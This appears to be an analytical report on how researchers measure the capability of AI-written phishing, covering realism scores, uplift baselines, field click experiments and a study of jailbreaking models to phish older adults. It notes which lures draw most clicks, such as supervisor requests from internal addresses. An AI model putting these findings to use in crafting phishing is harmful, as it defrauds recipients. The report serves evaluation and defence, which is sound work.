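# AI-generated phishing: what realism scores show about attacker capability, and whether to publish the generators

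## Phishing, realism scores and attacker uplift

Phishing is fraud in which someone sends a deceptive message to make the recipient click, disclose something or pay. Much of it is sent by email, but it also comes by text message, social media and phone call. *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026), a news summary from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that 43% of UK businesses had a cyber breach or attack and that phishing was the most frequent type. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted just over a million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026).

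Official definitions of phishing vary in scope. The glossary entry *phishing* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists several, and most describe it as tricking people into giving up sensitive information. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, also covers messages that get malicious code to run on the victim's computer.

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, can write fluent phishing messages, and researchers and AI developers now test how convincing these messages are. They often collect a realism score, which is a rating of how genuine, plausible or convincing a message seems. The rater can be a person or a language model, known as an LLM judge. A high score may not measure how much AI helps attackers. We therefore need to consider what the scores do show about an attacker's gain, and how much of the systems that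 write the messages researchers should publish, given that fraudsters could use them too.

### Generic and spear phishing

Generic phishing is one message that goes out unchanged to many people. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular recipient.

Suppose a librarian is organizing a book fair in her town. A generic phishing message, also sent to a hundred thousand strangers, says her mailbox is nearly full and she should log in to keep it. A spear-phishing message mentions the fair and asks her to open a list of exhibitors. In each message, the story and the request together make up the lure. The mailbox lure could apply to almost anyone, but the book-fair lure fits only her, and a person or program had to find out about the fair before writing it.

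MITRE also counts messages aimed at a single company or industry as spear phishing, so two studies can use the term for quite different amounts of tailoring. More tailoring does not always help the attacker. One participant in Francia and colleagues' study distrusted a message because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of that person's job.

### The stages of an attack

The message text is a small part of a phishing attack, which can be outlined in six stages. Each of the usual measures covers only one or two of them.

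| Stage | What happens | What records it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The attacker picks recipients | None of the usual measures |
| Writing | The attacker produces the lure | Realism score |
| Delivery | The message reaches an inbox, or a filter stops it | Share of messages that arrive |
| Click | The recipient opens the link | Click rate |
| Disclosure | The recipient gives up a password or other information, or agrees to pay | Count of people who do so |
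| Gain | The attacker ends up with money or useful access | Conversion rate, losses |

Research on AI-written phishing focuses heavily on the writing stage. In *SoK*, a survey of 56 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide the content of a phishing message into a false scenario or identity, a requested action, cues that press the recipient to comply, and a link or other means of acting. They deliberately leave out delivery and password harvesting.

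Francia and colleagues' study illustrates how researchers obtain a realism score. They recruited 180 working adults in the US and had a language model, GPT-4o, write eight phishing emails for each of them, using four levels of workplace detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100, and the average over 1,436 ratings was 60.2. They also chose what they would do with each message, and in 36.9% of cases they chose to open the link. Francia and colleagues call this choice "click intention" and are right to distinguish it from clicking, because participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, no link worked, and nothing went to a real inbox. The study was designed to compare emails with more and less personal detail. It included no human-written emails for comparison, so the 60.2 average doesn't show what AI added.

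*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses a general problem with such scores under the term construct validity, which means whether a measure captures what researchers care about or only a narrow stand-in that is easy to score. AI can raise a score through superficial fluency without improving the capability the score is meant to measure. A phishing email with perfect grammar and a pleasant tone is a likely example.

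A click rate is the share of recipients who open the link, so it measures a real action. Francia and colleagues contrast their survey with a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, who sent AI-written messages to around 7,700 people and counted clicks. Click rates still need care, because some studies divide by the number of messages sent and others by the number that arrived. If 1,000 messages go out, 600 arrive and 60 people click, the click rate is 6% of messages sent or 10% of messages that arrived.

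Real campaigns give the best measure of the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed campaigns over a year, from the moment the fake pages went online to fraud on the victims' accounts. Of the 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages they recorded, at least 7.42% gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. A small group of very successful campaigns accounted for 89.13% of the victims, so an average over many messages may poorly describe the few campaigns that do most of the damage. All of the campaigns studied ran before modern chatbots existed, and the rate for AI-written lures could be higher or lower.

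The stages multiply. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, and remark that phishing is just one step of an attack. The chance of overall success is then the product of the chances at each step, given success at the step before. For a simple phishing campaign that comes to:

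expected gain = messages sent × share delivered × click rate among those delivered × conversion rate × value of one success

A higher click rate doesn't necessarily produce more victims. Suppose an attacker sends 100,000 messages, half arrive, 4% of those recipients click, and 5% of those who click become victims. That makes 2,000 clicks and 100 victims. Now suppose AI doubles the click rate to 8%, but the extra clickers are warier and stop at the login page, so only 2.5% of those who click become victims. A study that counted clicks would report a doubling to 4,000, but there would still be 100 victims.

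### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with an AI system beyond what the same attacker would achieve without it. To measure it, a study has to observe both conditions. It also has to account for the attacker's skill, because comparing a skilled researcher's AI-written messages with a careless criminal's spam mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of skill.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describe the standard way to measure such a difference, the human uplift study. Researchers give some people access to an AI system, usually at random, and compare their performance on a task with performance without that access. Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Organizations also use "uplift" differently. According to the *Principles and Guidelines*, the research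 organization RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute applies the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, which involve no human performance.

The measured uplift can depend on the baseline, which is the set of messages or methods used for comparison. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that out of every hundred delivered messages, old bulk spam gets 1 click, a skilled human's messages get 10, an AI tool already on the market gets 9, and a new model gets 10. The new model's uplift can correctly be reported as nine clicks against the spam, one against the existing tool, or zero against the skilled human. Ratios add to the confusion, because a rise from 1 click to 2 can be reported as "one more in a hundred" or "double".

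*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university in which AI-written emails, posing as messages from inside the organization, worked as well as emails by communications professionals. AI was no more persuasive than those professionals, but the result is still alarming because AI could help a fraudster who writes badly and cannot hire one.

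AI developers face this choice whenever they judge a new model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model among the possible baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and reports that developers don't consistently specify which they use. If the baseline moves with each release and five successive models each raise the click rate by one percentage point, each increase looks small and the five-point total is never reported.

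The control group in a trial raises the same problem. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its thresholds at material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". But it describes uplift studies as comparing a group that has access to the frontier model with a group that doesn't. That comparison measures uplift beyond public tools only if the group without access may use every other public tool, including older AI. Paskov and colleagues found that the spread of AI into everyday work makes a proper control condition hard even to define.

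### Novices, criminal groups and states

Attackers who already write well have less to gain from AI writing help. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast how much AI would help with social engineering and phishing over the following two years. It predicted "uplift" for states and organized crime groups and "significant uplift (from low base)" for novices. The low base matters because a novice can improve a lot and still be less dangerous than a criminal group that barely improves. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* again expected novices to gain from a low base, and AI to improve existing techniques more than create new ones. Both documents are expert judgments that draw partly on classified intelligence, and neither publishes measurements behind the ratings.

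Murray and colleagues built nine attack scenarios, with attackers ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states, and estimated how far the AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses above a baseline with negligible AI. Amateur phishing showed the largest rise, which is consistent with the NCSC's view, but the estimate has weak support. Human experts assessed only a ransomware scenario. The phishing figures came from a language model simulating five experts, based on scores from two tests of hacking skill, neither of which covers social engineering. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that gap and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Across all nine scenarios, they found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones.

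### Three kinds of gain

AI could make phishing messages more convincing, make them cheaper to produce, or enable people to produce them who could not write them before. A system may have only one of these effects or all three, and each requires different evidence.

*More convincing messages* raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. Murray and colleagues call this efficacy uplift and express it as the expected probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. Realism scores are evidence only about the part of this gain that comes from the text.

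Cheaper messages can matter even if they are no more persuasive. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one tailored email at $0.002 to $0.004, and at under one cent in the most expensive setting. A person who spends even a few minutes on each message cannot match that price. But it covers only the model's fees. Fake websites, delivery and turning passwords into money cost extra, and whether an attack is profitable depends on what a click is worth. In Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of change. The simulated experts cited the greater risk of detection by law enforcement and attackers' lack of infrastructure.

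*Access* concerns who can attack at all. The NCSC noted in 2024 that generative AI can produce lures without the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away, which removes an obstacle for attackers writing in a foreign language. Criminals were already selling ready-made phishing kits to beginners before chatbots arrived, so it isn't obvious what baseline to use. To detect a gain in access, a study would need to compare real beginners using the AI system with others working without it. Realism scores for messages that experts elicited from a model don't measure this gain.

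Murray and colleagues' measure of volume uplift multiplies attempts per attacker by the number of attackers, so it combines the effects of cheaper attempts and wider access in one figure. The difference between these effects may not matter to a defender counting incoming messages, but it probably matters to a developer deciding who should not have access to a model.

### What to publish

To run tests like these, researchers build a generator, the whole system of code, prompts, model and data handling that produces the messages. Generators are dual-use, meaning that the same work can be used for both protection and harm. A company can use a generator to train its staff or check its email filters, and a criminal can use it for real phishing. Controlled access is an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing, in which researchers share material only with vetted applicants, under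 conditions.

Whether to release a generator depends largely on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. This is the baseline problem applied to society instead of a single attacker. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied a marginal-risk framework to an early study of AI-written spear phishing, published by Hazell in 2023. It found little analysis of how well the protections in email services and operating systems already stop such messages, and none of how openly released models would help an attacker get around them. The paper adds that such a gap does not make a study's analysis flawed, but it means the study has not shown how much risk an open model would add.

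## Experiments that sent messages and counted clicks

A click experiment sends harmless phishing messages to real people and records who opens the link. Researchers usually run one within an organization's security training, where staff already receive mock phishing, or with volunteers who have agreed to receive emails without knowing exactly why. They divide the recipients into groups, called arms, and send each arm a different kind of message. If the assignment is random, a difference in click rates too large to be luck must come from the messages.

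Every phishing message has a writer, a lure, a supposed sender and some amount of tailoring. A study that changes several of these at once can't show which one people responded to, so a higher click rate may not be due to AI. For example, language models wrote the spear phishing in two of the best-known experiments, but 10% of recipients clicked in one and 54% in the other.

### Personalized phishing at a university

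The 10% comes from the larger experiment. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent mock phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The experiment had four arms, comparing spear phishing with generic phishing and emails written by language models with emails written by people.

| Arm | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
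|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Spear phishing, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The university's administration and staff council insisted on a briefing, so a week before the first phishing email all employees received an announcement of the training, with material on how to spot phishing. The announcement told them to delete suspicious emails and not to click on links, even if they guessed that a message was part of the exercise. The phishing emails then arrived over two weeks.

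Czybik and colleagues argue that the briefing makes their click rates a lower bound, citing an earlier field experiment in which people who had received no warning clicked more. This is reasonable for the rates themselves, but it's less clear that the ratio between two arms is also a lower bound. A warning might deter people from clicking in a familiar password-reset email more than in a personal invitation, which would exaggerate the advantage of tailoring.

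The university also whitelisted the sending server so that its spam filter would let the emails through. The experiment therefore didn't test most of the delivery stage. Filtering might not have made much difference, since the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested it on. But a filter could still flag a real attacker's emails because of their server or domain names, even if it wouldn't flag the text.

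A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human spear phishing emails, spending seven minutes on each of 100 recipients and using the same public information and supposed senders as the language models. The study chose these recipients at random from all the employees with public information, which makes this its fairest comparison. They clicked more than twice as often as the recipients of the models' emails. Ninety-nine delivered emails is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval (a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 17% to 34%, well above the models' 10%.

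The language models wrote worse spear phishing than an expert in a hurry, but they saved the seven minutes the expert spent. The researchers used small models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and ran them on their own hardware, partly for privacy. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and might close the gap.

### Whether tailoring triples the click rate

Czybik and colleagues report that LLM-based spear phishing "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing, and their paper's introduction gives the factor as 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives both "three times" and a factor of 2.4 for the same experiment.

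Part of the confusion comes from inconsistent denominators. The paper says that its click rates are based on delivered emails, which is true for the generic arms. But the published 10.0% for LLM spear phishing is 330 clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent, which one of the paper's tables lists as delivered. Only 3,177 arrived, so the click rate for delivered emails is 10.4%.

The factor of 2.74 seems to have a different origin. It equals the click rate for all spear phishing, including the 24 clicks on the human expert's emails, divided by the rate for all generic phishing. BIFOLD's 2.4 matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%, the rate for the human-written generic email.

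A much larger problem is that the headline comparison involves different kinds of people as well as different kinds of email. A message can't be tailored to someone the sender knows nothing about, so the 3,731 employees with no public information about them all went into the generic arms, where they made up 86% of the employees. Everyone in the spear-phishing arms had public information about them.

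Czybik and colleagues anticipated this and included a control. They randomly chose 600 employees who did have public information and sent them generic emails, half written by a language model and half by a person. The appendix to the version of the paper on the research group's website reports the counts.

| Email to people with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Rate among delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
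| Spear phishing, LLM | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, LLM | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, human | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

The rates in this table were recalculated from those counts. The paper gives 10.0%, 6.0% and 4.7% because it divides these three totals by emails sent. The ratios that follow are also new calculations. The paper's final version, in the USENIX Security proceedings, repeats the 10.0%, the 24.2% and the factor of 2.74.

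Among people with public information, LLM spear phishing got about 1.5 times as many clicks as the LLM's generic email (95% interval from just under 1 to 2.4) and about 2.1 times as many as the human-written generic email (1.2 to 3.5). The first interval just includes 1, which would mean no advantage. Pooling the two generic emails gives a factor of 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5). Tailoring probably helped, but the like-for-like figure is closer to a doubling than a tripling, and the 32 clicks on generic emails are too few for a precise estimate.

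Click rates in the generic arms also depended on who received the email. The LLM's generic email was identical for everyone who got it, but 6.8% of recipients with public information clicked, compared with 3.2% of those without. Perhaps people with an online profile read their work email more often, or are more used to hearing from strangers. The headline comparison includes this difference between people in the apparent effect of personalization.

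Even the corrected ratios combine the effects of tailoring and subject matter. The human-written generic email was a password-reset message, closely modeled on ones staff had seen in earlier training. The LLM's generic email invited them to a staff survey. The spear-phishing emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations. The subject alone may have made employees more likely to click on a conference email than on a password reset. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to send an untailored conference invitation as well.

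For the same reason, the near tie between the two generic arms (3.7% and 4.1%) is weak evidence that people and models write equally good generic phishing, since it rests on one survey invitation and one password reset. Delivery rates also differed far more than chance would explain. Among people without public information, whom the researchers split at random, 88% of the human-written emails arrived, compared with 79% of the LLM-written ones.

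### More information, fewer clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of LLM spear phishing into three groups of similar size by how much public information was available about them. The click rate was 12.7% in the group with the least information, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% in the group with the most. The opposite trend would be expected if every extra detail made an email more convincing.

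Their explanation is that the models stuck to the facts when given only a few, but paraphrased and drifted off the subject when given many. The measurements behind this are suggestive at best. One measurement was the share of profile wording that reappeared in the email. Its median was 17% for the group with the most information and 18% for the other two, a difference that hardly seems large enough to explain a halved click rate.

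Another possible explanation is that the groups differ in wariness. Someone with a long public record may be a senior academic who gets dubious invitations every week and has learned to ignore them. The generic emails allow a rough check because they went to employees in all three groups. Across the two generic arms (again from the appendix counts), 10 of 183 people with the least public information clicked, as did 12 of 181 in the middle group and 10 of 183 with the most. People with long public records were therefore no warier of generic phishing than the others. This favors the view that something was wrong with the non-generic emails, though such people could still be wary of academic invitations in particular.

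If so, personalization barely raised the click rate among the people the models had the most information about, from 5.5% for generic phishing to 6.3% for spear phishing. Nearly all of the advantage came from people with less information online.

*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, reports a related result from a professional services firm. Emails that a model had tailored to the recipient's organization led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that very personal emails may arouse suspicion. It also reports that AI-personalized emails did better than generic ones, but the generic emails came from past campaigns, so other changes since then could have contributed to the difference.

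### How AI-written emails reached 54%

The 54% comes from an experiment about one-seventy-fifth the size, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

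| Arm | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Email by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

(Most of the counts here follow from the published percentages, and the intervals from the counts.)

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed "on par with human experts". The two click rates are almost identical, but with about 25 people in each arm, the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment does show that the AI's emails worked much better than the control emails, since the bottom of the AI's interval is above the top of the control's.

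That comparison makes AI look more effective than it is, because the control email was weak. Heiding and colleagues adapted it from ordinary spam. It offered a research workshop and asked for payment, whereas the experts' email offered the reader a place on a research project. Anyone who replaced the control with a relevant, well-written message would expect more clicks. The rise from 12% to 54% measures the difference between crude and competent phishing, and the human experts got the same increase without any AI.

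The comparison with the experts has a different weakness. The AI tailored each email to its recipient's work and interests, but the experts sent their whole arm a single email about an interdisciplinary project that would suit almost any student or researcher. The two approaches tied. Heiding and colleagues point out that the experts' email would work less well on a more varied audience, which is a fair argument for the value of automation. But the study didn't test how well the experts would have done if they had tailored each message. An expert did so at TU Braunschweig and got more than twice the models' click rate.

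An error also made the link in 11 of the experts' 24 emails cover far more of the text than the researchers had intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as planned (38%). Heiding and colleagues caution that the numbers are too small to establish that the error raised clicks. If it did, the experts' real rate was lower than 54%, and the AI would have outperformed that particular email. If it didn't, the difference shows how much click rates can vary by chance in groups this small.

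When participants signed up, they gave their affiliation and field and were told that they would receive targeted marketing emails, but not that the study involved phishing or that their clicks would be tracked. The university's ethics board approved this deception, and the participants learned the truth afterwards. Without the deception, they would have been on their guard, but it also gave them a reason to expect emails from strangers about their own field, like the ones the AI wrote. Employees at TU Braunschweig, by contrast, had been told to delete anything suspicious.

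Some participants may never have seen their email. Heiding and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint that only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, and they suggest that the true click rates could be higher as a result. But dividing the 44 clicks by 60 would give 73%, which is surely too high. They counted people as active if they claimed the gift card within a week or clicked, which excluded anyone who read the email, distrusted it and forgot about the gift card, but no one who clicked.

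*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, who tested 112 people in 2023. Between 19% and 28% of recipients clicked on ordinary phishing emails, 30% to 44% on emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% on emails that people wrote using a method based on the psychology of deception. A year later, emails written by AI did as well as those written by people, which Heiding and colleagues read as a significant improvement in the models.

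The models had surely improved between the two experiments, but the click rates are a poor measure of how much. The AI's rate rose by at least 10 points, while the human experts' rate fell by at least 15 and the control's by at least 7. Human experts are unlikely to have become that much worse at phishing in a year, and the participants and emails had changed. A good part of the narrowing gap between the AI and the experts came from the drop in the experts' rate.

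### One brief for a human and a model

The university experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI matched communications professionals, comes closest to isolating the effect of who wrote the email. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave a communications professional and GPT-4 identical briefs for three emails. They lightly edited the human's emails so that each pair matched in supposed sender, subject, degree of personalization and urgency. Each of 9,129 employees received one of the six emails. All six appeared to come from inside the university, as if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account, and they bypassed the email filters.

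| Lure | Human-written: clicked | GPT-4: clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Announcement about an upcoming event | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

These percentages are shares of all recipients. GPT-4 led overall by 1.2 percentage points. Bethany and colleagues mark the difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is just below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. Nearly all of the difference comes from the event announcement, the only lure with clearly different click rates.

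The experiment also recorded whether people who clicked went on to enter data on a page that asked for their login details. About 44% did, whether a human or GPT-4 had written the email. So in this case the people behind the AI's extra clicks were no more likely to stop at the login page, and the click rate was a fair guide to how many people entered data.

With more than 4,000 recipients for each author, chance differences between recipients are no longer much of a problem. Chance differences between emails remain a problem because only one human took part and each author contributed a single email per lure. GPT-4's event announcement may have done better because GPT-4 writes better announcements, or because this one happened to turn out well. Sending it to another thousand people wouldn't show which. It would have helped to collect one announcement from each of ten professionals and ten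 from GPT-4.

Bethany and colleagues edited the human's emails to resemble the AI's and chose the lures themselves. This made the pairs comparable but left part of an attacker's skill untested, since a good attacker may succeed mainly by choosing the right story. The result shows that GPT-4 could write an email around a given lure about as well as a professional writer.

### The lure can matter more than the author

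In Bethany and colleagues' experiment, the click rate for GPT-4's emails ranged from 0.3 percentage points below the rate for human-written emails to 3.7 points above it. The supervisor's request had a click rate about 17 points higher than the job offer, whether GPT-4 or a human wrote them. People who entered their data gave reasons consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the internal email address at 4.77 as an influence on their trust, and urgency at 3.43. However, only 34 of the 463 people replied, and they were explaining a mistake after the fact.

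*Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analyzes a much broader set of simulations, covering three years of mock phishing at 36 organizations and over 68,000 delivered emails. It also finds that success differed substantially between scenarios. A company's industry made a significant difference too.

Similar phishing emails can get different click rates. In two password-themed campaigns that TU Braunschweig ran in 2024, before Czybik and colleagues' experiment, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of non-academic staff clicked. The password reset email in the experiment got 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest the rate may have been lower because employees had grown more alert or because more of them were on vacation. People wrote all three emails, so AI doesn't explain the differences.

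It is risky to read much into a high click rate for AI-written phishing unless a matched human-written email was sent alongside it. Weinz and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Czybik and colleagues, sent mock phishing emails to 36,699 recipients at three organizations. Click rates passed 30%, particularly in the smaller companies, and LLM-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. A 30% rate is well above the 10% at TU Braunschweig, but only about 8 points above what Bethany and colleagues' human writer achieved by invoking the recipient's supervisor.

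### Why 10% and 54% are not on one scale

Emails written by human experts, without help from a language model, got clicks from 24% of recipients in one study and 54% in the other. The setting alone must account for much of that 30-point gap, and it presumably affected the AI's click rates as well. The two headline figures therefore don't show that AI phishing succeeds between a tenth and a half of the time, or that Heiding and colleagues' AI was five times as good as Czybik and colleagues'.

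Dividing the AI's rate by the experts' in each study, to adjust for the different settings, gives about 0.4 at TU Braunschweig and 1.0 in Heiding and colleagues' experiment. But the experts had different tasks. One wrote a separate email for each person in seven minutes, while the others perfected a single email for a group. The models also differed, since Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model far stronger than the small ones at TU Braunschweig. The higher ratio could reflect a better model or an easier comparison, and we can't tell which from these two studies.

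The recipients also differed. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers around universities, many of them probably students, and the experts' lure was an academic opportunity. In Bethany and colleagues' experiment, employees in student roles, such as teaching assistants, clicked at a rate of 14.1%, compared with 11.6% for faculty and researchers. This modest difference suggests that a younger population can't by itself explain a jump from 10% to 54%, and that what people had heard beforehand and the appeal of the lure probably mattered more.

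A trial with older adults adds a third figure, which is not on the same scale as either of the others. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who agreed to take part in a behavioral study on emails. Each received between one and three AI-written phishing emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. Measured against the 268 emails sent, the success rate was only 4.5%. A study that sends more emails to each person will tend to report a higher share of people who clicked, even if the emails are no better.

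Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people as "compromised", although the trial recorded only that they opened the link. They acknowledge that volunteers who know about a study and receive several emails within days may be unusually cautious. The trial shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made them more likely to click.

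The emails in this trial came from several companies' models. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's model succeeded, and none of the 33 from OpenAI's did. These counts are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because the emails used different templates and, with so few clicks, one unusually appealing offer could produce the whole difference.

### What would isolate AI authorship

Czybik and colleagues' experiment is a good starting point because its four arms cover every combination of author (human or model) and tailoring (generic or individual). The same design could answer the question directly with two changes. First, it should include only people for whom both the human and the model could tailor a message, and assign them to the arms at random. Second, the lure and the supposed sender should be the same in all four arms, as they were within each of Bethany and colleagues' pairs.

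For each lure, the experiment would need many emails from the model and many from a large group of human writers. The analysis would have to treat the emails, as well as the recipients, as a sample. Otherwise it could show only that one email beat another. The writers and the model should work from the same information, and nobody should edit their emails afterwards to make them more alike.

The experiment would also have to be large. If the true click rates are those that Bethany and colleagues observed, 10.9% for the human's emails and 12.2% for GPT-4's, it would need roughly 10,000 recipients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even before allowing for variation between emails. An experiment with 25 people per arm would almost certainly miss a difference of that size.

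Researchers should decide in advance whether to calculate the click rate per email sent, per email delivered or per person, and they should also count what people do after clicking. They can warn participants beforehand if every arm receives the warning, but the result will then apply to people who have just been warned.

Such an experiment would still measure only whether a model's text works as well as a person's. To measure uplift, researchers would have to recruit writers with the same skills as the attackers they worry about, give half of them the AI system, and send out the messages each half produced. None of the experiments described here did this. Their human writers were phishing experts and a communications professional, and the weakest human-written baselines were recycled spam and an old training email.

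## Realism ratings and whether they predict clicks

Researchers who can't send phishing emails to real inboxes, or decide they shouldn't, usually ask people or language models to rate the messages. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field experiment would have required sending deceptive emails about real coworkers to real workplaces. Ratings are also quick to collect, especially when a language model can score thousands of emails. Whether a rating can substitute for click data depends on how the researchers obtained the rating.

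### How researchers make a realism score

A realism score depends on the scale, the raters, what the raters know, and the messages used for comparison, and the main studies differ on all four.

| Score | Scale | Raters | What the raters knew | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, automated | Yes or no on eight features | Three LLM judges | Definitions of the features | Reported phishing |
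| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, user study | 1 to 5 | 70 people recruited online | That they were judging quality and suspiciousness, but not that AI wrote any of the emails | Reported phishing and genuine emails |
| Francia and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 180 working adults | That every message was AI-written, simulated phishing | The same model with more or less personal detail |
| Heiding and colleagues, suspicion | 0 to 100 | Two language models | That they should look for suspicious emails | Genuine emails and other phishing |
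| Heiding and colleagues, quality | 1 to 5 | The researchers | That their own tool wrote the emails | AI-written emails from 2023 |
| Czybik and colleagues | 1 to 6 | 19 employees who had clicked | That the email was part of phishing training | The other emails in the experiment |

Some of these scales measure suspicion, so a lower number means a more convincing message.

Raters' expectations can matter as much as the emails they read. *Phishing IQ tests measure fear, not ability* reports an experiment in which 40 people took quizzes on spotting phishing emails. The share of phishing in the quizzes ranged from 25% to 100%, but the number of emails people called phishing was unrelated to the number that were. They may have answered based on how much phishing they expected.

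One remedy is to mix genuine emails with the phishing and measure how well people tell them apart. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* uses a short version of the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, a laboratory task. Participants learn that some of the 40 emails are phishing and rate each from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The test then compares how often they flag phishing with how often they flag safe emails, because someone who calls every email suspicious would catch all the phishing without showing any ability to tell the two apart.

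### Generated emails against reported ones

The largest set of scores comes from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. Its researchers had five language models write 17,916 emails tailored to 200 social media users. For comparison, they took 6,000 emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection of reported phishing and kept the 3,937 that language models classified as spear phishing. Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether each email had certain features. No model judged its own emails.

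| Feature | AI-written (lowest to highest model) | Reported phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 78% to 100% | 33% |
| Emotional manipulation | 74% to 99% | 54% |
| Personalization | 75% to 92% | 9% |
| Natural language | 100% | 51% |
| Specific request | 79% to 94% | 64% |
| Credible sender | 57% to 88% | 15% |
| Links, formatting and similar features | 98% to 100% | 78% |

The eighth feature was whether an email reflected the recipient's circumstances. Between 87% and 98% of the AI-written emails did, depending on the model. The researchers couldn't score the reported emails on this feature because they had no information about the recipients.

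These gaps are very large, but they are poor evidence of uplift because ordinary reported phishing is a weak baseline. An email usually enters a collection of reported phishing because somebody recognized it as phishing, so a spear-phishing email good enough to fool its recipient is less likely to be included.

It is also unclear how much of the baseline was spear phishing. Models selected its emails as targeted, personalized attacks, but the judges found personalization in only 8.6% of them. The judges' scoring rule was stricter, requiring several personal details, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, more than nine-tenths of the baseline lacked the tailoring that the AI-written emails had by design. A person writing to the same 200 users with the same information would surely have scored above 9%.

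The selection of emails also favored the AI. The models could decline to write an email when they had too little information about someone, which removed some of the weakest cases, but no similar step removed the worst of the reported emails.

The researchers conclude that the advantage comes mainly from the social media context and not from fluent writing. They point out that the gaps are widest for personalization and sender credibility, and narrower for specific requests and technical features. But natural language, the most direct measure of fluency in the set, has a gap of 49 percentage points. To separate the two explanations, the same models would have had to write emails without personal information.

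### A high score and a genuine-looking email

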